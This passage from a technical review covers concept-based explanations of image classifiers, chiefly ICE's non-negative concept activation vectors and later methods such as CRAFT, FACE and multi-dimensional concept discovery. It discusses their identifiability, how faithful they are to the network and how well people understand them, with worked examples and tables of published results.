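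| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of scores equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

NMF's error is only slightly above PCA's, which is the lowest possible, so requiring non-negative values reduces accuracy very little here. NMF's vectors are also much more stable than PCA's. But an error of 0.57 is large in absolute terms, so a few concepts leave much of the activation in the residual. How much the residual affects the logit depends on the class weights.

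PCA has a further weakness when all the photos belong to one class. In its usual form, it looks for directions in which the activations vary, so it can miss something that every photo contains. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which may appear in every photo of a dog. NMF has to account for the activations themselves, including what they all share.

### Different concepts from the same activations

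Even if a factorization rebuilds every activation perfectly, its concepts may not be the only ones that do. For any invertible r by r matrix Q,

SP = (SQ)(Q⁻¹P)

so SQ and Q⁻¹P fit the data as well as S and P. Fu and colleagues explain that the ban on negative numbers excludes many choices of Q, but not always all of them. They disregard choices that only reorder or rescale the concepts, since these are unavoidable and usually harmless.

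Suppose V has only two rows, (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). The NCAVs from the worked example reproduce both exactly:

(4, 3, 2) = 2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 2)

(2, 3, 4) = 1·(2, 1, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 2)

The analyst can also reproduce the two activations by using the activations themselves as the concepts, or by using a pair of vectors in between. The class weights are still (1, 1, −1).

| Concepts | Scores for (4, 3, 2) | Scores for (2, 3, 4) | Importances |
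|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 |
| (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) | 1.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 1.25 | 4, 0 |
| (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 5, 1 |

All three explanations have no residual and give the same logits, 5 for the first activation and 1 for the second. But the second concept counts against the class in the first row, has no effect in the second and supports the class in the third. Comparing the rebuilt logit with the original can't show which explanation is right, because the two match exactly in all three.

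Fu and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. All non-negative combinations of the NCAVs form a cone that starts at the origin. This cone must contain every activation and stay within the region where all coordinates are non-negative. In the example, the activations (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) span a narrow cone, and (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) span the widest one allowed. Any pair of vectors that spans a cone between these two can also serve as the NCAVs.

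More varied data can remove the ambiguity. The four positions of the first worked example, without the residual, include one with only concept 1 and one with only concept 2, so the narrowest and widest possible cones are the same. The factorization of these positions into two concepts is therefore unique, apart from order and scale.

A common condition for this is separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces it to work on aerial images, where it means that each material has at least one pixel to itself. For ICE, each concept would need a position where no other concept is present. Separable scores determine the narrowest cone but do not by themselves rule out a wider one. According to a theorem in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), an exact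 factorization with r equal to the rank of V is unique up to order and scale if the scores and the NCAVs are each spread widely enough, in a sense less strict than separability.

Photos of one class may not meet these conditions. The receptive field of a position on a zebra's flank also covers some of the animal's outline and the grass behind it. If no position shows stripes alone, NMF could assign what the positions have in common to concepts in several ways.

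Researchers can also add a criterion to choose among the solutions. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) names minimum volume as the main alternative to separability. The minimum-volume criterion selects the concepts that enclose the data most tightly. In the example, these are the two activations themselves, with importances of 5 and 1. A preference for NCAVs with many zeros would select (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), with importances of 3 and −1. Each rule gives a definite solution, but the activations don't show which rule suits the network.

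Other factorizations have their own conditions. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) studied when a method is certain to recover the components that produced a set of images. PCA recovers them if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and correspond to perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, requires the components to be independent and at most one of them to be normally distributed.

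Concepts in photos often violate these conditions. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The concept "darkness" strongly influenced the prediction, and most photos of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background. A method that mixed darkness with the lantern's other features would misstate how much each one contributed.

### How often the ambiguity shows up

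Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, give an example using the Swimmer dataset, which has 256 images of a figure with a backbone and four limbs. Each limb is in one of four positions. Seventeen components reproduce all the images exactly, one for the backbone and sixteen for the limb positions. But because every image contains the backbone, NMF can also attach parts of it to the limbs. In their runs with 16 or 17 components, NMF split the backbone among the limbs in amounts that depended on the random starting values. The same could happen to a feature that every photo of a class contains.

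Lu and colleagues found more agreement, with different algorithms reaching clearly different local minima in only four of more than 400 experiments. In the others, the results matched after reordering and rescaling, or after a rotation, as long as the errors were similar. But a rotation changes the explanation, because it replaces the NCAVs with different vectors that have different importances. On the real datasets, individual components matched only when the algorithms had fully reached a minimum, and even a slightly higher error left many unmatched. These datasets consisted of faces, sound recordings and word counts, so the agreement may not hold for activations.

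An analyst can test for this by repeating the fit with different starting values and matching the NCAVs across runs by cosine similarity. A concept that appears in only some runs is a weak basis for a claim about the network. Appearing in every run makes a concept more credible, but the algorithm may converge on the same one of several equally good solutions each time.

### Choosing the number of concepts and the class

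The analyst must choose r, the number of concepts, before the fit. With r = 1, the best concept for the four positions in the worked example is (0.81, 0.53, 0.24), with an importance of 1.10. The resulting logit is 2.92 instead of 2.5, and the concept that counted against the class is no longer visible because it has been averaged into the single concept. With r = 3, the three channels themselves could serve as the concepts and would reproduce any activation perfectly, but the explanation would only restate the class weights. A larger r usually reduces the residual, so the analyst can't choose the best r from the error alone.

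Khalafyan and colleagues propose a criterion for choosing the number of components for a collection of grayscale images. They increase the number of components until every pixel of every image is relatively brighter in at least one component and relatively dimmer in at least one other. This happened at 14 components for Swimmer and at 26 and 30 for two collections of faces. They report that around these numbers, the components changed little with noise or different starting values. The criterion could suggest a value of r for activations, but because it doesn't involve a classifier, it can't show that the resulting concepts matter to the network.

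The analyst also chooses which photos to factorize. In ICE, as in ACE and CRAFT, the analyst normally repeats the factorization for every class, so the third concept for "zebra" has no particular relation to the third concept for "horse". To compare the two classes, the analyst can keep the zebra NCAVs and apply the class weights of both. Suppose the horse weights in the worked example are (0, 1, 0.5). The importances for "horse" are then 1 and 2, and the photo's horse logit is 1·1 + 0.5·2 = 2. Per unit, concept 1 favors "zebra" over "horse" by 3 − 1 = 2, and concept 2 favors "horse" by 3. This comparison works for photos similar to those used in the fit, but a photo of a horse may contain patterns that the zebra NCAVs cannot reproduce, and these end up in the residual.

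## How faithful and how understandable the non-negative vectors proved

An explanation built from NCAVs can fail because the rebuilt activations lead to different predictions from the original ones, or because people cannot recognize the concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested NMF, PCA and k-means clustering for both failures. They expected a trade-off between faithfulness and understandability.

### Two measures of fidelity

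Let F(x) be the network's output for image x, and let F̂(x) be its output when the classifier head receives the rebuilt activation SP instead of the original. Zhang and colleagues compare the two in two ways:

label agreement = (number of images for which F and F̂ predict the same class) / (number of images)

relative error = Σ|F(x) − F̂(x)| / Σ|F(x)|

In the second formula, the outputs are logits for each image's true class, and the sums run over all the images. In the earlier example with four positions, the relative error was 8.7%.

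The two measures, label agreement and relative error, can conflict. Suppose a photo has logits of 10 for "zebra" and 6 for "horse", and the rebuilt logits are 8 and 5. The predicted label stays the same, but the relative error for "zebra" is 20%. For another photo, the original logits are 10 and 9.8 and the rebuilt ones are 9.9 and 10. The relative error for "zebra" is 1%, but the label changes to "horse". An analyst who wants to split a logit into contributions needs a low relative error, even if the labels all agree.

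### PCA first, NMF close behind

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one adapted to the CUB bird photos. They split both after the last feature map and fitted a separate factorization for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species, with r from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. When they compared labels, they considered only the top five classes, which makes agreement more likely than considering all 1,000 would.

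PCA was the most faithful on both measures, NMF was close behind, and clustering was the worst. Fidelity improved as r increased, but the gap between PCA and NMF widened. Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by noting that NMF can't use negative numbers and has no constant term, whereas PCA subtracts a mean first. They add that when r increases, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds the next best one, but NMF has to readjust all its vectors.

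Fel, Boutin and colleagues found this order for the error in the activations. They also found that, on ResNet-50, PCA's rebuilt activations were farther from real ones, with a score of 0.36 compared with 0.29 for both NMF and clustering. Because PCA can produce negative values, the head may receive inputs unlike any it had in training.

Even a faithful approximation is sometimes wrong. When a wrong explanation would have serious consequences, Zhang and colleagues suggest discarding the original head and classifying images with the approximation itself. The explanation then matches the model exactly, but the model is less accurate. With 30 or more concepts, accuracy fell by 2% to 5% for NMF and PCA.

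Later measurements suggest that the number of concepts needed depends on the task. Researchers at the University of Melbourne re-implemented ICE for *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) and tested it on groups of 4 to 14 bird species. Averaged over all settings, ICE's labels matched the network's for 88.9% of the photos. Agreement dropped sharply with only five concepts, to 20% or less in the worst cases, and using more than 15 concepts hardly improved it.

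In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) applied ICE to networks that sort photos of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds.

| Network | Original F1 | F1 with eight NCAVs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 74.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
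| ResNet-152 | 76.8 | 74.4 |

With five concepts, the F1 score for ResNeXt-50 was only 63.7, but seven concepts were enough to match the original model. These scores compare each model with the true diagnosis. They are weaker evidence of fidelity than label agreement because two models can have the same F1 score and make different mistakes. The test set also had only 140 images.

### Matching a concept to its examples

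To test whether people could recognize the concepts, Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one of nine groups. There was one group for each pairing of the three factorizations with three settings: ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Inception-V3 on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 on birds.

Each question showed a photo with one concept highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five prototype photos. Participants chose the candidate that matched the highlighted region and described each candidate in one or two words. They practiced on five photos and then answered questions about 15 more.

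The researchers extracted ten concepts per class and used the five most important as candidates. They picked one of these at random as the correct answer and took the photo from the 10% of test images in which that concept scored highest. The table gives the average share of correct answers; guessing would give 20%. The Bonferroni-corrected p-values are for the difference between NMF and clustering.

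| Setting | NMF | Clustering | PCA | p-value, NMF and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF had the highest average in all three settings and did significantly better than PCA in each (p < 0.001). Its advantage over clustering was significant only for Inception-V3, where clustering did not do significantly better than PCA (p = 0.754). Zhang and colleagues conclude that NCAVs are at least as interpretable as vectors from clustering, and the results support that conclusion but not a stronger one.

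The descriptions give weaker evidence. The researchers converted them to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the average cosine similarity between participants' descriptions. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this was 0.59 for NMF, 0.56 for clustering and 0.52 for PCA. With Inception-V3, the figures were 0.57, 0.53 and 0.49. These differences were not significant. On the bird photos, NMF and clustering both reached 0.70 and PCA reached 0.59, a significant difference.

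Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts reported 78.3% confidence but were right 37.8% of the time. Those who saw NMF concepts reported similar confidence, 77.7%, but were right about twice as often. Confidence was significantly lower for PCA than for NMF only on the bird photos.

Participants also rated how well they understood the explanations and how satisfying, sufficient and complete they found them. Across these four ratings in three settings, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference among the methods, which was satisfaction on the bird photos. Clustering scored 4.1, NMF 3.7 and PCA 3.0, and only the difference between clustering and PCA was significant in the pairwise test.

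### Limits of the matching test

In the clustering condition, Zhang and colleagues substituted k-means on positions in the feature map for ACE, assuming that the resulting vectors would resemble those from ACE's image segments. The study therefore compares two ways to factorize the same activations and does not show how ICE performs against the full ACE procedure.

The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%. If this rule applied to the 15 test questions, someone who guessed every answer would have about a 40% chance of being excluded, and the remaining guessers would average 27% instead of 20%. PCA's scores of 37.8% and 40.0% are therefore closer to guessing than they look. The rule probably removed more people from the groups with the hardest concepts, so it more likely hid part of NMF's advantage than created it.

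Choosing photos with very high concept scores makes the task easier than ordinary use, where a concept may be faint or mixed with others. This was reasonable for testing whether people can recognize a concept at all, since the photos must show the concept clearly. But it means 74.4% is an estimate for the clearest examples.

The fidelity and human tests also used different numbers of concepts. Limiting the loss in accuracy to 2% to 5% requires at least 30 concepts, whereas participants saw five out of ten. The study therefore did not test whether people can understand an explanation with 30 concepts.

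The main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' study is that participants predicted which examples belonged together, not what the network would do. They justify the matching task by assuming that people who can predict a model's output understand it better, but someone could answer every question correctly without knowing whether the concept raised or lowered the logit. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) call such tasks an oversimplification that can't measure insight into the model.

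### Are factorized directions easier to recognize than single channels?

Factorization would be unnecessary if people understood a network's individual channels as well as they understand NMF concepts. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in three experiments with 481 participants. Each question showed nine photos that strongly activated a channel or an NMF concept, along with nine contrasting photos. Participants then chose which of two new photos belonged with the first group, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

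The researchers selected 80 channels per network. For each channel, they took the 300 photos that activated it most, factorized the layer's activations for those photos into ten concepts, and used the concept that was most often the strongest. In ResNet-50, participants were right 83.5% of the time with NMF concepts and 78.8% with channels.

In the first experiment, if all the strongly activating photos showed fish and the contrasting ones showed dogs, people could answer by looking for a fish without noticing which pattern the photos shared. For the second experiment, the researchers chose contrasting photos with similar subjects, though they think this only partly removed the subjects' influence. The difference grew, with 85.1% for NMF and 76.2% for channels. In VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. All three differences were significant. People found NMF concepts easier to recognize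 in deeper layers, but there was no significant trend for channels.

The NMF concepts also affected the logit at least as much as the channels did, so the clearer concepts were no less relevant to the network. The experiments support using NMF over single channels, but like the matching task, they test whether a group of photos is coherent.

Non-negativity does not make every component understandable. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, factorized tables of similarities between photos for 162 vision models and asked people to interpret 1,059 of the resulting non-negative dimensions. Raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the dimensions most specific to one model, compared with 4% of those that many models shared. The unclear dimensions mattered as much as the clear ones for reconstructing a model's similarities. These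 dimensions come from similarities between whole images instead of from feature maps, so they are not NCAVs. But if NCAVs follow the same pattern, an analyst who presents only the concepts people can name may leave out a large part of what the network represents.

### Predicting the network's answers

In a stricter test, people predict the network's output for new images. Fel and colleagues ran this test with CRAFT, which factorizes the activations of image crops and ranks concepts differently from ICE. The scores below use the same scale as the earlier comparison of ACE with heatmaps, where 1 means that people given an explanation predicted the model's answers as well as people without one.

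| Task | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT, with a heatmap for each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In the last session of the husky task, people with the full CRAFT explanation predicted the model's answer 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without an explanation. The model had a known bias, which the concepts evidently helped people discover. In the leaf task, CRAFT was barely ahead of the best heatmap methods, which scored 1.13, and it did not help in the fox task. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' study, this one used the actual ACE method, and NMF concepts were more useful than ACE's in all three tasks. The difference can't be attributed to NMF alone, because the two methods also prepare and rank their concepts differently.

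The Melbourne researchers tested ICE's vectors in this way by asking seventy people to predict which of four bird species the network would choose. Half saw the concepts with their weights for each class, as in ICE. The other half saw a decision tree, which checks one concept at a time until it reaches a species. People were right 62.8% of the time with ICE's linear explanation and 74.7% of the time with the tree (p = 0.02, one-sided test). In the computational tests, however, the tree's prediction matched the network's for only 78.7% of photos, about ten percentage points less than the linear explanation's.

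How the concepts were presented therefore affected people's predictions, and the less faithful explanation was more useful. Both scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the study had no group without explanations. Participants could have compared the bird with the prototype photos and chosen the most similar species, without learning how the network weights its concepts.

Some newer work tests more directly whether people understand individual features. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) ask people to predict where a feature will activate in a new image. They applied this test to vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active components.

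### Finding out what a network relies on

The least favorable result comes from Sixt and colleagues. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", that differ in leg position. In the training images, the animals' color and the shape of their body blocks also correlated with the class. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and found that the network relied on legs, color and shape, while background and posture had no consistent effect.

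In a study whose hypotheses and statistical tests were fixed before data collection, 240 people each saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw concepts in a format very similar to ICE's, and another saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's logit. After exclusions, people with the grid were right 80.8% of the time, while those with concepts were right 32.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the concept group, 81% wrongly judged the background to be relevant.

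The network's activations included negative values, so Sixt and colleagues tested vectors from a factorization without the non-negativity constraint, rather than NCAVs. The five concepts they displayed were also only weakly correlated with the logit (0.21 to 0.34). NMF on a network with ReLU might have done better, since Zhang and colleagues found that people had trouble with PCA's unconstrained vectors.

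But the participants' written comments point to a difficulty that NMF would not remove. Several noted that the whole animal was highlighted, so they couldn't tell whether its color, shape or posture mattered. An NCAV's heatmap has the same limitation, and the five example pictures for each concept did not resolve it here. Repeating the experiment with NMF and the same plain grid would show whether people learn more about a network from the concepts than from looking at its predictions.

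## Later methods that change the factorization or the importance estimate

ICE factorizes a class's activations into concepts and then estimates how much each concept affects the logit. CRAFT (Fel et al., 2023) changed both steps, and several later methods build on it.

### Factorizing crops

CRAFT uses one row of V per crop, a rectangular piece of a photo, whereas ICE uses one row per position in a feature map. To get the row, the analyst enlarges the crop to the network's input size, runs it through the network up to the chosen layer, and averages the feature map over its positions. NMF then approximates V by SP as before.

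Fel and colleagues chose crops to avoid the gray padding around ACE's segments. Networks often train on crops, so crops resemble their training images more than padded segments do. Using crops also limits the information in each row. A row from a crop that shows only grass can't carry information about the zebra, whereas a row from a position over the grass in the full photo can. However, enlarging a crop makes its textures coarser than in the original photo.

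Averaging over positions removes the grid that ICE enlarges into a heatmap, so CRAFT needs another way to locate a concept. Fel and colleagues compute how fast a concept's score changes with each pixel. The score comes from an iterative search for the best fit, not from a formula, so they use implicit differentiation. At the best fit, no allowed change in the scores reduces the error. If the activation shifts slightly, the scores must shift to keep this true, which gives a set of linear equations for their rates of change. With these rates, any gradient-based heatmap method can explain a concept score instead of a logit. For "chain saw", the maps mark the engine, the blade, a person's head, the vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk as separate concepts.

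### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

When people can't interpret a concept from the last layer because it mixes several patterns, CRAFT splits it:

1. Take the 10% of crops in which the concept scores highest.
2. Run them through the network only as far as an earlier layer.
3. Factorize those activations into new, narrower concepts.

The analyst can repeat this for any sub-concept that is still unclear.

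Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 experts in machine learning and 37 other people. Participants saw five crops from the same class and picked the one that came from a different concept. Experts were right 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for the sub-concepts, not a significant difference (p = 0.18). The other participants were right 61.1% of the time for the original concepts and 67.0% for the sub-concepts (p = 0.043).

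In a second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two it fit better. Both groups of participants chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. Crops in a narrower category usually resemble each other more, so this result shows that the sub-concepts are more uniform, but not that the network uses them separately.

### Sobol indices

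At layers before the last, ICE measures importance by averaging gradients, which describe only tiny changes. CRAFT varies the amounts of all the concepts over a wide range and measures how much each one affects the logit. For a photo with concept scores s_1 to s_r, it draws random multipliers M_1 to M_r, independently and evenly between 0 and 1. It multiplies each score by its multiplier, rebuilds the activation and runs the classifier head. After many draws, the total Sobol index of concept i is

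T_i = E[Var(logit | all multipliers except M_i)] / Var(logit)

The numerator is the variance of the logit when M_i varies and the other multipliers stay fixed, averaged over all settings of the others. The index is 0 if the concept never affects the logit and 1 if all of the variation involves it.

Take the earlier network in which the zebra logit rises with the amount of stripes, a, until a reaches 1 and then stays at 1. A photo has a = 3, and its grass adds another 0.5 to the logit. With multipliers, the logit is

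min(3·M_1, 1) + 0.5·M_2

In the actual photo, both multipliers are 1. The gradient is 0 for stripes and 0.5 for grass, so ranking by gradient puts grass first. But removing the stripes would lower the logit by 1, and removing the grass by only 0.5. The variance is 1/12 for the stripes term and 1/48 for the grass term, which gives indices of 0.8 for stripes and 0.2 for grass.

The indices can add up to more than 1 when concepts interact, because each concept's index includes the joint effect. For example, if the logit is M_1·M_2, neither concept has any effect without the other, and each has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57.

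A Sobol index has no sign, so the analyst has to find out separately whether a concept counts for or against the class. If only average pooling and a dense layer follow the cut, the logit is a constant plus c_1·M_1 + c_2·M_2, where c_1 and c_2 are the concepts' contributions, and the first concept's index is c_1²/(c_1² + c_2²). In the earlier photo with four positions, the contributions were 3 and −0.5, so the indices are 0.97 and 0.03. They would be the same if the second contribution were +0.5.

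Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images. They removed or added concepts in order of importance and recorded the network's output, which changed faster with the Sobol order. The test favors Sobol indices because it removes a concept by setting its scores to zero, which is one end of the range over which CRAFT varies them. TCAV scores are also a weak baseline because they discard the size of each effect.

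### Extraction as dictionary learning

In the other 2023 paper, Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe ACE, ICE and CRAFT as versions of one procedure. The first step, finding the concepts, is dictionary learning, which approximates each data point as a weighted sum of entries from a shared dictionary P, with weights S.

A sparse autoencoder also fits this description. It trains a neural network ψ to compute the scores from the activations, together with a dictionary P, by minimizing

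‖V − ψ(V)P‖²

with a limit on how many scores may differ from zero. Scoring a new photo takes one pass through ψ instead of a search for the best fit. In the version that Fel, Boutin and colleagues built, ψ ends in ten ReLU outputs, so the scores can't be negative, but the entries of P can. They showed its three most important concepts for "rabbit" next to those of the other methods but did not include it in their numerical comparison.

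For that comparison, they also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how well the rebuilt activations match the real ones as a group. This is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to become the other set. K-means can do badly on this measure because it replaces varied activations with a few cluster centers. The table adds two networks to the earlier ResNet-50 results, and lower values are better throughout.

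| Method | Relative error, EfficientNetV2 | Relative error, MobileNetV2 | Distance, EfficientNetV2 | Distance, ResNet-50 | Distance, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| K-means | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| NMF | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, also found that NMF's reconstruction error was only slightly above PCA's. On photos of skin lesions, the error for ResNet-50 was 0.27 with PCA, 0.28 with NMF and 0.37 with k-means.

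### Importance at the last layer

Fel, Boutin and colleagues treat the second step, estimating importance, as attribution. The formulas that heatmap methods use to rate an image's pixels can also rate its concept scores. Most of them become very simple at the last layer, where the head is linear. The table applies these formulas to the photo with four positions, where the concepts had importances of 3 and −1 and average scores of 1 and 0.5.

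| Method | What it computes at the last layer | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Importance | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient times score, integrated gradients, occlusion | Contribution | 3 | −0.5 |
| RISE | Average logit with this concept intact and the others at random strength | 2.75 | 1 |
| VarGrad | Variance of the gradient when noise is added | 0 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | Share of the logit's variance | 0.97 | 0.03 |

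(The paper's appendix gives half the contribution for integrated gradients. But the gradient is constant here, so averaging it and multiplying by the score gives the full contribution. The ranking is the same either way.)

Fel, Boutin and colleagues call gradient times score, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE optimal because all four rank concepts by their contributions, which is the best order of removal at this layer. They prove a similar result for a test that removes random groups of concepts and correlates the sum of each group's importance values with the fall in the logit, where all four methods have a correlation of exactly 1.

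The plain gradient can fail these tests because it may rank a concept first even if the photo doesn't contain it. Sobol indices can fail when some contributions are negative. Suppose three concepts contribute 5, −3 and 2, for a logit of 4. Their indices are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Removing the concepts in that order takes the logit from 4 to −1, then 2, then 0. Removing them from largest to smallest contribution takes it from 4 to −1, then −3, then 0, which is lower at the second step. CRAFT's measure is therefore more useful at earlier layers, where the head is not linear and there is no exact contribution to calculate.

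The proofs apply to any set of concepts. Different factorizations can rebuild the same activations, and the contributions from each would pass these tests perfectly. A perfect result therefore confirms that the explanation's arithmetic is correct but doesn't show that the concepts were well chosen.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the four blocks of ResNet-50 and recommend using the last layer, because both the concepts and the importance estimates generally scored better toward the end of the network. This conflicts somewhat with CRAFT, which moves to earlier layers to split concepts into sub-concepts. Splitting a concept in an earlier layer may give clearer sub-concepts but less reliable estimates of their importance.

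### Adding the predictions to the factorization

NMF fits the activations without using the classifier head. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, object that the concepts may then rebuild the activations well but change the predictions. They choose S and P to minimize

½‖V − SP‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q), with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

Here p contains the class probabilities that the head computes from the original activations, and q contains those it computes from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p_k · log(p_k/q_k) over all classes. It is zero if p and q are identical. If p is (0.8, 0.2) and q is (0.6, 0.4), for example, it is about 0.09. λ sets the weight of this divergence relative to the reconstruction error.

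The standard multiplicative updates don't work with the extra term, so Bhusal and colleagues use gradient descent and set any negative entries to zero after each step. Otherwise they follow CRAFT, with crops 64 pixels wide, 25 concepts per class and Sobol indices.

The FACE paper compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on 10,000 correctly classified photos from ten ImageNet classes. The deletion score is the average loss of accuracy as concepts are removed in order of importance, so higher is better. The results are for ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

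| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

FACE had the lowest KL divergence and the highest deletion score, but also the largest reconstruction error. Its KL divergence was slightly lower than CRAFT's here, and the gap was larger for MobileNetV2 (0.221 for FACE and 0.400 for CRAFT).

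A high deletion score can also mean that one concept covers too much. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method could produce the sharpest possible decline by assigning the whole object to a single concept, which would explain no more than an ordinary heatmap. FACE's importance values were the most concentrated of the three, so overly broad concepts may partly account for its deletion score.

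### Does a small reconstruction error limit the change in predictions?

Bhusal and colleagues argue that a low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions", because a head with large weights can turn a tiny error into a large one. This is too strong. Their example uses a linear head with fixed weights, W_h. If the rebuilt activation differs from the original by δ, the logits differ by W_h·δ, and

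‖change in logits‖ ≤ ‖W_h‖ · ‖δ‖

where ‖W_h‖ is the most by which the head can stretch a vector. For a given network, this is a fixed number, so reducing the reconstruction error far enough must bring the logits as close to the originals as desired. The probabilities follow, because softmax can't turn an arbitrarily small change in the logits into a large one.

For the photo with four positions, the class weights (1, 1, −1) have length 1.73 and the average residual (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) has length 0.245. The logit can therefore be off by at most 0.42, and the actual error was 0.2.

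The bound is much less useful when the residual is large. Suppose the residual is 57% as long as the activation, similar to the relative error for NMF on ResNet-50. Suppose also the cosine between the activation and the class weights is 0.3 and the constant b is zero. The bound then allows an error of 0.57/0.3 = 1.9 times the logit. At realistic reconstruction errors, the bound therefore guarantees little about the predictions. ICE's results are consistent with this, since it had the lowest reconstruction error but the highest KL divergence.

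The KL divergence gives a different bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in the class probabilities sum to at most √(2·KL). For a KL divergence of 0.220, this is 0.66, so up to 33% of the probability could still move between classes.

### How much the extra term contributes

Bhusal and colleagues attribute FACE's results to the KL term, but their tests leave this uncertain. When they varied λ for ResNet-34, the average KL divergence was 0.302 at every value they tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, then rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. The term has practically no weight at λ = 10⁻²⁵, so the small penalty they recommend, λ = 10⁻⁵, did no better in this test than leaving the term out. All these divergences are also higher than the 0.220 in the main comparison, which used the same network and the same numbers of images and concepts.

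If the optimizer always found the true minimum, a larger λ could never increase the KL divergence, so the increase means that the optimizer did not always find it. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching the probabilities of 1,000 classes is hard with a large penalty.

The starting values made a large difference to FACE's results. For the class "golf", random values gave a KL divergence of 1.49 and a deletion score of 0.39, while FACE's usual values, based on a singular value decomposition, gave 0.09 and 0.92. Part of FACE's advantage over the other methods may therefore come from its starting values or its search procedure.

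Another test supports the KL term. Replacing it with the squared error of the logits raised the average KL divergence from 0.220 to 0.315 and lowered the deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824. Running FACE with λ = 0 and the same starting values would show more directly what the term adds.

No human study has evaluated FACE, and Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term could affect how well people understand the concepts. In one example, a network classified celebrity photos by attributes such as gray hair. For the gray hair class, CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead, and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. Editing the hair color in the photos would test that conclusion more directly than comparing the three explanations.

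### Concepts with several dimensions

An NCAV is a single direction, but describing related activations may take several. In Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a subspace, which contains all weighted sums of a small set of vectors. To find the subspaces, they express each position's activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. They then cluster activations that can be expressed in terms of one another this way, and use PCA to find each cluster's main directions.

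The part of the activation space perpendicular to all the concepts becomes an extra concept. The contributions then add up exactly to the logit, apart from the constant b. In the photo with four positions, the two NCAVs would contribute 3 and −0.5 and the extra concept −0.2, for a total of 2.3, the true logit.

Vielhaben and colleagues call this property completeness and regard it as a guarantee that the concepts relate to the model's reasoning. But ICE's equation also becomes exact once it includes the residual, and even randomly chosen subspaces would give contributions that add up. The amount left for the extra concept is more informative. They measure it with

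η = 1 − ‖w_⊥‖²/‖w‖²

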